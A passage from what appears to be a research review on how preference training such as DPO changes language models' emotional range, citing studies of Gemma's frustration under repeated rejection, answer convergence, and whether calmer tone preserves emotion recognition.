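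If a question had three answers, the weights that favoured popular answers would be about 72%, 21% and 6%. These weights made the models worse at predicting new human answers than equal weights did, in all four combinations of model and dataset. Weights that favoured unpopular answers did too. Random weights had the same effect, so preference training can reduce a model's coverage of human answers even if raters don't prefer bland ones.

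DPO had a similar effect. The researchers first fitted each model to the human answers with equal weights, then ran DPO on pairs of those same answers. DPO then moved the models' answers further from human ones in all four combinations. Without the first step, DPO moved them closer in three of the four, probably because the pairs also gave the models new examples of human writing.

This experiment is the best available control for the effect of preference itself, because the training text stays the same and none of it comes from a model. But it measures coverage of human answers, and a model could lose coverage by becoming wordier or more formal. Yuan and colleagues did not label the answers by emotion, and explanations of how magnets work probably contain little emotion. If voters liked vivid answers, preference weighting could make a model more emotional while reducing its coverage. A researcher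 could test the effect on emotional range by repeating the experiment with answers to people in distress and recording which emotions each version of the model expresses.

### When the aim is to write less emotionally

Developers sometimes have good reason to narrow a model's emotional range. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and ordinary questions, then repeatedly rejected their answers. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more over 70% of the time. One reply included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Models from outside Google reached that level less than 1% of the time.

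Tuning seems to have caused much of the difference in frustration between Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Soligo and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of frustrated replies, before any emotion appeared, reworded them, and had base and tuned models continue from there. The continuations were highly frustrated 6% of the time for tuned Gemma, 2% for base Gemma, and never for tuned Qwen or OLMo. The researchers don't know which part of Gemma's tuning was responsible, but the result shows that tuning doesn't always make models less emotional.

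Training Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of replies reduced the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%. Each pair matched a frustrated reply to a puzzle with a calm reply to the same puzzle, but frustration also fell on questions unrelated to puzzles. Gemma expressed less negative emotion than before even when another model's messages were meant to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Imitation training on 650 calm replies did not help.

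This is strong evidence that a small amount of preference training can lower emotional intensity far beyond the situations in the training pairs. The training also makes the average tone less negative. The study did not test whether Gemma's fear and sadness became harder to tell apart.

Gemma could still write in a distressed way after DPO. When Soligo and colleagues started its replies in the middle of an extreme outburst, 38% of the continuations remained highly frustrated. But as well as changing the wording, DPO lowered a measure of emotion in the model's middle layers, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. Lower activation doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the distinction between emotions, and the same applies to Claude's shift towards restrained emotions.

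### Similar answers can express different emotions

Research on the general variety of language models' answers can easily be misread as evidence about emotion. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that answers to open-ended prompts are very similar, both between models and across repeated responses from the same model. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers supposedly formed two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

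Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with newer models. About 80% of the answers used a river, while the rest used many other images and did not form a second large group. The broader claim counts two answers as convergent if their similarity score is above 0.8. They also found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed this threshold because they answered the same prompt. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the models' answers probably do converge somewhat, but without human answers for comparison, nobody knows how much of that convergence is unusual.

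The same problem would affect a study of emotional replies. "You must be terrified about the scan" and "You must be nervous about the scan" are almost identical by most measures of text similarity, although they name different emotions. A high similarity score would therefore be poor evidence that a model had stopped distinguishing terror from nervousness.

As Li and colleagues report, *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes much of the low variety in models' output to raters' preference for familiar text, which could also favour stock phrases of sympathy. The paper's remedy, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes it, is to ask a model for several answers with their probabilities in a single request. This might also bring out the model's rarer emotional tones.

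### A steady tone and exact recognition

An assistant may also keep a steady tone on purpose, so we can't tell much from its tone about how well it has understood a user's feelings. A good nurse speaks calmly to both a frightened patient and a nervous one, but she may sit with the first and explain the procedure to the second.

Tuned models tend to respond to negative emotion with something milder. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) examined how Gemma, Llama and Claude models replied to and continued social media posts. Posts expressing anger, disgust, fear or sadness often led to neutral or joyful text. This is a real shift in tone in the continuations, but in the replies it may just be tact, since people also try to calm someone who is afraid.

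Zhang and Zhong found that, by default, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B rarely answered anger with anger or disgust with disgust, even though probes could identify these broad emotions fairly well from the models' hidden states. When instructed to be very emotional, the same models expressed sadness more often, including to many users who weren't sad. A researcher who measured only intensity would have counted this as an improvement, even though the writing was no more precise.

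Other results also suggest that a model can still recognize emotions when its tone becomes calmer. After Soligo and colleagues used DPO to make Gemma's tone calmer, its score on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, did not fall. Keeman's probe results also suggest this, but a model could confuse fear with nervousness without either result showing it. Models don't always keep this ability, as the drop in accuracy at naming emotions in the Kardia-R1 experiments showed.

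To test whether replies still reflect the difference between a frightened user and a nervous one, a researcher could collect a model's replies, before and after DPO, to the paired messages about the hospital scan, which describe the same situation with different emotions. Readers would see only the replies and guess whether each user was frightened or nervous. If they guessed correctly 75% of the time for both sets, DPO would not have reduced how much the replies reveal about the user's emotion, even if their wording had become much milder. If accuracy fell to 55% after DPO, the model would have largely stopped adapting its replies to the difference, even if they still sounded warm.
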